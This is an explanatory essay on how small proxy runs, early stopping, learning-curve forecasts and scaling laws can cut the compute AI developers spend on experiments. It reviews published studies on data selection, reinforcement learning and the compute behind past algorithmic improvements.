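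The target was only about seven times as large as the proxy and took 44 times the compute, so the result doesn't show how well small models choose data for a frontier model. In principle, a team can predict crossovers by fitting a scaling law for each collection and extrapolating. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing this, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at a single size. The trends for different collections often seemed to cross, but real crossovers were hard to tell from noise.

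On most benchmarks, scores varied between repeated billion-parameter runs, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some collections. If small models vary as much and one collection is truly better by 1 point, the worse one would score higher about 36% of the time with one run on each. Ranking them correctly 95% of the time would take about 22 runs on each. Those 44 runs at 150 million parameters would use as much compute as one run at 1 billion.

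Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used the same models in *Signal and Noise* to find out which benchmarks make small tests reliable. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores across models by the fluctuation in a single model's score over its last few saved versions. Neither quantity alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio correlated with it at 0.79. The fluctuation within one run also closely tracked the variation between repeated runs, so a team can estimate the noise without repeating the run.

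They then replaced the usual scores, such as the share of correct answers, with a measure of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which can show progress before the model gets any answers right. The table shows the effect on the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in billion-parameter models, and on the decision accuracy of 150-million-parameter proxies for a billion-parameter target.

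| Benchmark | Signal to noise, usual score | Signal to noise, probability | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
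| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The gains in mathematics are less useful than they look because Heineman and colleagues score the large models the same way as the small ones. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore means that small models predict which large model will assign higher probability to the correct answers, but not necessarily which will solve more problems. When Magnusson's team instead tried to predict the share of problems the large models solved, using probabilities from small models made the programming benchmarks predictable but left predictions for the two mathematics benchmarks near chance.

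Other changes helped a little. Averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3% for proxies with 60 million parameters. Ranking the collections by 16 MMLU subjects with high signal-to-noise ratios was more reliable than using all 57.

How developers train the proxy also matters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) draws on more than 20,000 runs, with proxies of roughly 70 to 125 million parameters. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 (1 would mean identical rankings). At much lower learning rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three types of proxy. The usual settings for training a small model well are therefore not necessarily the best for choosing a large model's data.

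### Stopping runs early

A company can also save compute by abandoning experiments that look unpromising partway through. This works at any model size, so it can help even with experiments that a company can't shrink. The simplest method is to train every run in a sweep (a set of runs that differ in a few settings) for a fifth of its planned length and continue only the current leaders. For a sweep of *n* runs of which *m* continue, the share of the full compute is

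0.2 + 0.8 × *m* ÷ *n*

If eight runs are compared after 20% of training, continuing only one takes 30% of the compute needed to finish all eight, continuing two takes 40%, and continuing four takes 60%. The danger is stopping a good run, because some runs start slowly and finish well. For example, a run's loss may stay flat for a while as its learning rate rises, even though the model is still learning.

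Researchers therefore look beyond the curve, using what they know about the settings and remember from similar runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can do the same. They showed a model the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, together with the settings, a description and parts of the code, and had it predict the curve at eight later points. Their skill score is 0 for a forecast no better than repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. The table compares the best language model for each kind of run with the best program that only extends the curve.

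| Runs | Number | Best language model | Best curve-fitting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 150 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 150 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 150 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs uploaded by the public | 232 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Language models had only a small advantage in pretraining, where the curves are smooth and the first tenth of a run contains most of the useful information. They had a larger one in reinforcement learning, where success rates jump around and a run's description and code help predict the outcome. The public runs were the hardest to predict, mainly because their owners had recorded few measurements. A company that logs its runs densely should get better predictions, especially if it keeps the logs of old runs. When Zhao and colleagues added the full curves of three related runs to the prompt, the error on loss curves fell by 39%.

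A test of the forecasts replayed ten pretraining sweeps with 85 runs in total, six sweeps from the open project Marin and four from DCLM. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was given the first 20% of every run and chose one run per sweep to continue. On average, the chosen run's final loss was within 1% of the gap between the sweep's best and worst runs from the best. To get equally close by continuing the runs that were leading at that point, one had to keep a quarter of the Marin runs and half of the DCLM runs. The forecasts cut the training budget by 33.5% for Marin and 42.6% for DCLM compared with that method, and by about two thirds compared with finishing every run.

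The savings depend much more on whether the forecasts rank the runs correctly than on how accurate they are. In a simulation, an error shared by a whole sweep lowered the skill score without changing which run the forecaster picked. But in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sweeps, the forecasts did no better than keeping the current leaders. The evidence also comes from only ten sweeps, and the replay allowed a single decision at a fixed point, whereas a researcher can check a run as often as they like.

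Zhao's team also trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that stopped one part of the network from learning after the observed first 20% of training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and named the better run in all 36 pairs. The run that was ahead at the 20% point turned out better in only 46% of pairs. This shows that a language model can use information that isn't yet in the learning curve. But all 36 pairs tested the same change, under different learning rates, schedules and random starts, so the result is closer to one correct judgement than to 36.

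Nobody has a reliable warning for runs that are about to fail. In one study, researchers matched 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones. At a point 2% of the planned training before the failure, the best language models rated the failing run as more at risk than a healthy one 73% of the time (chance is 50%). At 10% before the failure, this fell to between 61% and 67%. The researchers also simulated monitors that could stop runs during training, allowing one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best caught 41% of failures, excluding a rule based on the same statistic the researchers had used to label many of the failures. In Kyutai's logs for Moshi, failed runs used about 10% of the compute, so even a perfect warning would have saved less than that.

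### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Small-scale methods for reinforcement learning are newer than those for pretraining, partly because reinforcement learning used to take little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute then grew more than tenfold between its successive reasoning models o1 and o3.

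Khatri's team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a formula that predicts the result of a long run. Most of their experiments trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They measured the share of attempts that succeed on problems kept out of training, and fitted

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*M* ÷ *C*)^*B*)

*R* is the success rate after compute *C*, *R*₀ is the rate at the start, and *A* is the rate the run approaches with unlimited compute. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises.

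The formula shows how an early comparison can mislead. Suppose two methods start from 0.20 with *B* = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 0.61 and takes 6,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the faster method leads 0.35 to 0.30. After 16,000, the slower one leads 0.50 to 0.47. Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern in real runs. Smaller batches did better at first but levelled off sooner, and letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final success rate.

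For stable methods, the formula predicted the rest of a run well. The researchers fitted it to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and forecast the result at 16,000, and later fitted it to the first 50,000 and forecast the result at 100,000. But a forecast made halfway through a run saves at most half of its compute, while OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models that used at most a thousandth of its compute. The main ablations were also large, at 16,000 GPU-hours each, about a sixth of the largest run.

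Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02 in either direction. Calculating the network's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far outside this margin. Many other changes had much smaller effects, and a single run isn't enough to tell whether those are real. When the researchers removed the precision change from their final recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, but a larger mixture-of-experts model did worse, so a team that had tested only the smaller model might have wrongly dropped the change.

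Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that forecasts were less reliable outside the subject a model trains on. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Khatri's curve levels off, while the other rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. When the model trained only on mathematics, its later results stayed closer to the rising curve, but when the researchers added some programming problems, its results levelled off. The forecasts held up well for mathematics and for averages over many benchmarks, but much less well for programming and planning.

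Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided part of the difficulty by using chess, where even small models play well enough to be informative. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles for four of the sizes, with different amounts of pretraining. They couldn't estimate the ceiling from most of these runs, because the success rate was still rising when the compute ran out. But the loss after pretraining predicted how the models ranked after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99.

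They found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, which they saved at 14 points during pretraining. If the pattern holds more widely, a company can compare many pretraining improvements by loss alone, without repeating reinforcement learning for each. The evidence comes from models trained on the same kind of text for different lengths of time, so it doesn't cover changes to the text.

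### Small models as guides to post-training

Predicting a longer run of the same model doesn't show whether a small model can stand in for a large one. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tried this in mathematics by fitting a power law to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and using it to predict the performance of a 72-billion-parameter model, which is only 2.25 times as large as the largest model used in the fit.

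Rankings of training methods are less stable than forecasts for a single method. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares algorithms for training models that use tools over many steps. With smaller models, algorithms that encourage more exploration clearly beat GRPO, a standard method. At 3 and 7 billion parameters, GRPO matched or beat them. The likely reason is that stronger models already find enough successful attempts to learn from. A researcher who tested only the smallest model would have adopted a more complicated algorithm that gave no benefit at larger sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model also trained with a different reward, so size may not be the only cause.

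*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) covers about 240 runs with eight algorithms and four model sizes up to 7 billion parameters. The ranking of the algorithms changed with model size, with the task, and with how strictly the researchers marked the answers. Scores differed by only about 1 percentage point between variants of the loss function, the formula that training minimises, compared with about 10 between general types of training and about 50 between model sizes. Chance can easily reverse a 1-point difference, so some of the changes in ranking may not be due to model size. The results suggest that small runs can find the few large differences between methods and that testing minor variants often wastes compute.

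Researchers have also begun to transfer learning rates in post-training. The method in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps the full-size model but trains only some of its blocks during the search. With *k* blocks training, the best learning rate falls roughly as 1/*k* when the weights are updated in a 32-bit number format and as 1/√*k* when they are updated directly in a 16-bit one. Going from 2 blocks to 32 therefore lowers the best rate 16-fold in the 32-bit case and fourfold in the 16-bit case. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the method cut the GPU-hours of a search over 20 learning rates about tenfold. The scaling rules also held in reinforcement learning, but the researchers have not yet achieved a similar reduction in GPU-hours there when the model generates its own training attempts as it learns.

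Researchers can also use pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, to predict whether reinforcement learning will help the model before training starts. Suppose two models each succeed in 20% of their attempts. One always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@64 is 20%. The other solves every problem one time in five, so its pass@64 is almost 100%. Reinforcement learning can improve the second model a great deal, but the first has no successful attempts to learn from on the problems it fails.

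In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), fine-tuning on short, simple examples quickly raised a model's score, but such models then gained much less from reinforcement learning. The model with the highest score after fine-tuning was therefore often the wrong one to choose. Pass@*k* with a large *k* was a much better guide to performance after reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that models with a higher pass@*k* before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@*k* after it.

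*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proposes a test that needs no correct answers. The model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, and training continues until that reward is almost unrelated to correctness. Across seven models, those that trained longer before reaching this point gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the test used 5.6 times less compute. The test compares models under a fixed training method, so it can help a company choose which model to train further but not which reinforcement learning algorithm to use.

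## The scale at which past improvements were found

Small experiments can replace large ones in the search for better methods only if good methods stand out at small scale. Some evidence on this comes from how much compute researchers used to find the methods now in use, and from how the gains from those methods change as training runs grow.

### Compute in the original papers

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 (from Meta) and DeepSeek-V3 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute of all the training runs in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. The table shows six of the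 improvements.

| Improvement | What it does | Total FLOP in the paper | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Network design built around attention | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW (2018) | Variant of the Adam optimiser | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Not known |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Simpler normalisation layer | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
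| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model across many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention faster on GPUs | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

A single H100 at 25% utilisation could do all the runs in the Transformer paper in less than two days. Nine of the 36 improvements took negligible FLOP to find. They do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so the trained model would be the same and researchers don't have to train it to check. But testing such a method may still require a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO's developers used the equivalent of about 50 H100s because they were testing how chips share work.

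Barnett then asked how many of the improvements would have been possible if a regulator had capped researchers' compute. About half fell under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half fell under a cap of eight H100s. Researchers under a real cap would probably have found ways to use less compute, so these counts may overstate how many improvements a cap would have prevented.

Excluding the negligible cases, the compute per improvement grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. But the largest training runs grew faster. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate of 4.1-fold a year for the training compute of notable models. At these rates, the compute per improvement, as a fraction of the compute for a large training run, falls by almost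 40% a year and by more than 90% in five years.

Useful experiments grew in absolute terms, as Josephson suspects, but more slowly than the frontier, which gives some support to Davidson's position. The growth may also be weak evidence that researchers needed larger experiments. Barnett found that researchers with faster hardware used more FLOP, and some of them may have run larger experiments just because they could.

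These totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though not on the compute they needed, since they could have used less. Papers describe the experiments that worked, so the totals omit the failed attempts that came before. They also often omit the run that persuades a company to trust a method in a large model, which usually appears later in somebody else's paper and often takes much more compute than the original test. Barnett also didn't count the earlier research that each method builds on, or anything that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret.

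Kyutai's logs for Moshi give a rough idea of how much compute papers leave out. Final runs, ablations and safety analyses, which make up most of what a paper would normally report, used about 15% of the compute. If the same ratio held for Barnett's papers, the true totals would be about seven times the reported ones. Some improvements would then exceed the GPT-2 cap, but the original Transformer experiments would still use only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below any recent frontier run.

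### The claim that the best improvements need large runs

Josephson's conclusion that the most valuable improvements give their full benefit only at large scale comes from a paper by his group at XLab, *LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides improvements into compute-independent ones, which give a similar gain at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which give little gain or do harm at small scale but help a lot at large scale. The researchers estimated each gain from published results, then measured the compute-equivalent gain of some of the methods on a small version of GPT-2.

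| Method | Class | Gain from published results | Gain in the small test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 10 to 50 | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token uses only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 4.8 | No reliable result |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 in training, 12 in writing text | 0.91 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.7 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
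| Rotary encoding of token positions | Independent | 1.7 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 2 to 4 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Last three combined | Independent | No estimate | 3.0 to 3.1 |

The paper's abstract and Josephson's article both give the combined gain as 3.5. The difference probably comes from how the researchers counted FLOP. They multiplied the number of training steps by the chip's utilisation, which overstates the FLOP of any method that keeps the chip busier. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic in less time, so its gain in FLOP should be 1. Multiplying utilisation by time instead of steps gives FlashAttention and the plain model the same total to within 1%. With this correction, the combined gain is about 3.5.

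Josephson puts the test models at about 165 million parameters, but the paper's settings (8 layers of width 512) imply about 50 million, and the recorded GPU time fits the smaller figure. Each run used about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Josephson concluded from this evidence that the largest past improvements needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate", and that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. A reader disputes this in a reply under the LessWrong copy of the article. This is the same reader who argued that a gain may change with scale as long as it changes predictably. The reader points out that the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention were all first shown to work at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is about eleven hours on one H100 at 25% utilisation. The original discoveries may have taken 5 to 100 times less compute, with the larger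 runs confirming them.

Foley and colleagues' own sources support the reply. Their estimate for the Transformer comes from the original 2017 translation experiments, in which a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP outperformed a rival model trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. A larger Transformer trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP matched a group of models trained with 1.2 × 10²¹. The 10-fold to 50-fold gain was therefore already visible in runs about as small as Foley and colleagues' tests.

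The reader's other objection is that the group tested only one compute-dependent method properly, multi-query attention, and measured the wrong thing. This method speeds up a finished model and was never meant to lower the loss. When a model writes text, it stores a key and a value (the information a token passes on) for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. Ordinary attention stores a separate set for each attention head, while multi-query attention stores one set that all heads share. The memory this saves can be calculated without training a model. For a text of 100,000 tokens, a model with a width of 4,096, 32 layers and 32 heads needs about 52 gigabytes to store the keys and values in a 16-bit format with ordinary attention, and 1.6 gigabytes with multi-query attention.

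The method probably makes a substantial difference even at small scale. In the original 2019 tests on small translation models, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, with almost no loss of quality. Few people probably cared much about that speed at the time.

The reply has weaknesses. Large single advances are probably the easiest to notice at small scale, so these three may be unrepresentative. The versions used in today's models probably took larger experiments to develop. And comparing a 2017 experiment with a 2025 training run, seven orders of magnitude larger, understates how large the experiment was for its time. The larger Transformer used about 2% of the compute of the strongest system it was compared with. The same share of a 10²⁵ FLOP run today would be 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1,300 times the weekly output of a single H100 at 25% utilisation. So the history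 shows that researchers didn't need huge runs to discover these methods, but not whether an experiment's absolute size or its share of frontier compute is what matters.

### Measuring a gain at several scales

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the growth of training runs explains part of the measured pace of progress. They started from a widely used estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given loss 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and wanted to identify which algorithms were responsible. The figures below come from the 2026 revision of their paper.

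The experiments began with ablations on a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time and measuring the compute-equivalent gain. Pre-norm gave a gain of 1.87 over post-norm. The AdamW optimiser gave 1.67 over an older optimiser, rotary encoding 1.44, a newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) 1.17, and different learning-rate schedules less than 1.05. These gains are all small compared with the factor of 22,000.

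The gains are even smaller in combination. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, predicts a total gain of a factor of 21.7, but a direct comparison of the modern recipe with an LSTM gave 7.9. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one token at a time and updates a running summary, whereas a Transformer can use all the earlier tokens directly. Most of the shortfall came from the changes made to Transformers after 2017, which should have given a factor of 3.55 together but gave 1.33.

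Their explanation is that the parts of a modern recipe suit each other, so removing one does more damage than it would in an older design. Foley and colleagues' result fits this. They added improvements to a plain model instead of removing them from a modern one, and measured a combined gain of 3.0 to 3.1, slightly larger than the 2.4 to 2.8 expected from multiplying the separate gains. The size of the effect is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.33 from the post-2017 changes when they used fitted lines, but 2.7 when they compared individual training curves. A company that finds ten improvements with a gain of 1.2 each in separate small tests can't assume that together they will make a recipe six times as efficient, so it has to test the combination.

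That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they looked at whether the gains change with scale. Suppose the reducible loss of an old method falls with compute *C* as *aC*^−α and that of a new one as *bC*^−β. The old method reaches the loss of a new run of size *C* with compute *C*ₒ, where

*a* × *C*ₒ^−α = *b* × *C*^−β

Solving for *C*ₒ and dividing by *C* gives the compute-equivalent gain:

*g*(*C*) = (*a* ÷ *b*)^(1 ÷ α) × *C*^(β ÷ α − 1)

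If the two exponents are equal, the second factor is 1, the gain is the same at every scale, and the two loss curves are parallel lines on logarithmic axes. If the new method's exponent is larger, its line is steeper and the gain grows with compute. In that case, a single number for the gain is meaningless without the scale at which it was measured.

Researchers trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and found that reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's compute saving, as a multiple, therefore grows as *C*^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the compute of 2017, when the Transformer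 appeared, gives 77 times as much.

Their other scale-dependent change is the switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data to Hoffmann's. They used Hoffmann's formula to calculate this gain, assuming developers had followed Kaplan's rule exactly. By their equation, the gain is about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

For the compute of a notable 2023 model, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the whole reconstruction is

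352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The first factor, a gain of 352, comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule. The second, a gain of 3.7, comes from switching to Hoffmann's rule. The third covers everything the researchers treated as independent of scale, including a gain of 2 for mixture of experts that they took from the literature. Because gains multiply, they measured each factor's share of the total gain of 3,360 by its logarithm. The two scale-dependent changes account for ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360), or 88%, and the change to Transformers alone accounts for 72%.

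At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same changes improve efficiency only about 20-fold over eleven years, or 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year as compute grew. Using the first version of the study, Forethought estimated that efficiency doubled about every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with about every 7 months as training runs grew. Most of the progress at fixed compute came from the one-off introduction of the Transformer.

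The measured rate of progress also depends on which old method one picks for comparison. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same recipe seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2. A forecaster who reads the 63% as a rate of invention will wrongly expect it to continue on fixed hardware.

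### How far the slopes can be trusted

The fitted lines match the data closely, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6*pd* rule, and the 2023 estimate is for a scale about five orders of magnitude larger. Epoch AI also criticized the first version for extrapolating beyond the data. Even the 29-fold gap seems to rely on extrapolation, because the fitted LSTM curve reaches the loss used for that comparison only at several times 10¹⁷ FLOP.

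Small errors in slope therefore have a large effect on the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, keeping the lines fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had data, the total of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The statistical error of the fits is much smaller than 25%, but tuning could plausibly cause an error that large. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and left most other settings alone, whereas Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings at each size. Developers have also spent years tuning Transformers and far less time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

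Small runs were enough to show that the Transformer was the better design, but they left the size of its gain at frontier scale uncertain by a factor of more than 70. This uncertainty would hardly have mattered to a company choosing a design, since the Transformer is far ahead anywhere between 485 and 35,860. The sign of the slope difference was clear from models trained on a handful of chips. All of the final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older type of Nvidia GPU.

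The list of scale-independent changes is also uncertain. Forethought cites two later studies of mixture of experts in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One found a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The scaling exponent was 0.093 with the post-2017 Transformer changes and 0.089 without them. Gundlach and colleagues treat these as nearly the same, but the difference of 0.004, if real, would nearly double the gain between 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

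The forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that the study ablated six changes while the field has produced more than forty. The objection is fair for the total gain, but thirty-four more changes worth 10% each would multiply to only about 25-fold, and to less if they overlapped as the tested ones did. Another forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses the same experiments to argue that this kind of change has added little, less than 1.5-fold for five of them together.

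The reconstruction also leaves out better training text, which may have mattered more than any of this. Epoch AI thinks data explains much of the measured progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026, reports an experiment that combined model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 with training texts from 2019 to 2025. It found that changes to the text mattered more than changes to the model, but it calls it naive to conclude that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. If data drove much of the progress, small experiments may save less compute than the history of architecture improvements suggests, because they predict the effects of training text less well than the effects of architecture.

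### Improvements that small runs would miss

A gain that grows with scale can still be easy to find at small scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the smallest sizes Gundlach and colleagues compared, where most improvements are worth less than a factor of 2, so anyone testing it there would have kept it. Hoffmann's rule supports this point less well, because Kaplan's team had drawn the wrong conclusion from small runs.

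Small-scale experiments would be damaging if they led researchers to reject methods that win at large scale, and there are a few possible examples. Foley and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient at small sizes, but Transformers pulled ahead as models and data grew. If language had behaved like speech, a team that screened network designs on tiny models could have rejected the Transformer. Small experiments can also favor methods that stop helping at large scale. Forethought describes *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering the training text helps at low compute, but that the benefit shrinks with scale until not filtering is best.

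Nobody knows how common such reversals are, because the historical record can't contain improvements that researchers dropped after a small test and never retried. Barnett's list and Gundlach's reconstruction include only methods that passed whatever screening their inventors used.

A team can look for reversals by training at several sizes and comparing slopes, but the differences in slope are small. Suppose a new method is 30% less efficient than the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP but has a scaling exponent of 0.093 rather than 0.089. Its relative efficiency rises by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, so it breaks even shortly before 10²² FLOP and is about 1.4 times as efficient at 10²⁵, where it would save almost a third of the compute of a frontier run. In runs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gap in reducible loss would close by only about one percentage point with each tenfold increase,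 which is easy to mistake for noise or the effect of a slightly better learning rate. Adding a set of runs at 10²⁰ FLOP would double the range of compute over which the team could measure the trend, and each of those runs would use a hundred thousandth of the compute of the 10²⁵ FLOP run.

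## How much experiment compute remains after the savings

Small-scale methods reduce the compute needed to answer a single question. How much compute a whole research programme still needs depends on how many questions the company asks and how far researchers' labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

### Spending, need and marginal value

A company can spend far more on experiment compute than the minimum it needs to keep its present pace of progress. Neither its spending nor that minimum shows the marginal value of compute, which is how much faster progress would go with a little more.

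The invented company from earlier has experiment compute equal to nine final runs, enough for 90 tests that are each a tenth the size of the final run. If its researchers learn to get equally good answers from tests a hundredth the size of the final run, the same 90 tests take 0.9 of a final run, which is 90% less compute. But if the company then decides to run 900 tests, it uses as much compute as before. The marginal value of experiment compute could rise or fall. Each extra chip can now test ten times as many ideas, which is worth a lot if there are thousands of good ideas left to test and very little if the first 90 were much better than the rest.

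Published compute budgets already include the savings from today's small-scale methods. Kakao's search for a learning rate took about 5% of the compute of its final run, after muP had cut the search by nearly 80%. Subtracting another 80% for muP would count the saving twice. Similarly, OpenAI had published its forecast of GPT-4's loss by early 2023, so its 2024 research compute already reflects its ability to make such forecasts, and roughly 90% of that compute still went to work other than the final runs of released models. New methods can reduce experiment compute further, but only by as much as they improve on current practice.

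### Savings that companies reinvest

A company may run more experiments if each takes less compute, so its total experiment compute may not fall. When compute per experiment halves, the total falls by a quarter if the company runs 50% more experiments, stays the same if it runs twice as many, and rises by half if it runs three times as many.

Research budgets have kept growing while the methods improved. This is what we would expect if companies reinvest savings on experiments, as Amodei says they do with savings on training. But it is weak evidence, because investors' enthusiasm would have raised budgets anyway.

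Companies also choose between experiments and larger final runs. The forum post *How do top AI labs vet architecture algorithm changes* quotes a podcast interview in which the host asks Sholto Douglas why companies don't move chips from large runs and customers to research, if research is so short of them. Douglas answers that every pretraining team has to divide its compute between its research programme and scaling up its best recipe, and that all of them are trying to find the best split. At the best split, an extra chip is worth the same in either use. If experiments suddenly became far more informative, a company might therefore move chips towards them, and the saving would then increase experiment compute.

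The need for experiment compute is also rising. In Barnett's list of pretraining improvements, the compute used per improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If keeping up the pace of improvement takes that much more compute every year, a method that made all experiments five times smaller would offset less than two years of growth in a company's needs.

### A formula for combining compute and labour

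Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that gives output for any amounts of the inputs. The simplest one for AI research is the Cobb-Douglas form:

*Q* = *K*^γ × *H*^(1 − γ)

*Q* is research effort, *K* is research compute, *H* is researchers' labour, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, doubling either compute or labour alone raises research effort by 41%. Enough of either input can make up for any shortage of the other. For example, when γ is 0.5, a company with a hundredth of the compute needs a hundred times the labour to keep research effort the same.

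The constant-elasticity form is more general because it lets substitution be easier or harder than that:

*Q* = (γ*K*^((σ − 1) ÷ σ) + (1 − γ)*H*^((σ − 1) ÷ σ))^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a company could in principle do research with only one of them. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. At σ = 0 they combine in fixed proportions, such as one driver per lorry.

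The table applies this, with γ = 0.5, to a company that starts with one unit of each input, then gets a large amount of automated labour and no new chips. The last column instead shows how much of its original compute the company would need to keep its old pace with ten times the labour.

| σ | Research effort, 10 times the labour | Research effort, 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit with unlimited labour | Compute needed for the old pace, 10 times the labour |
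|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 | 23% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None | 10% |
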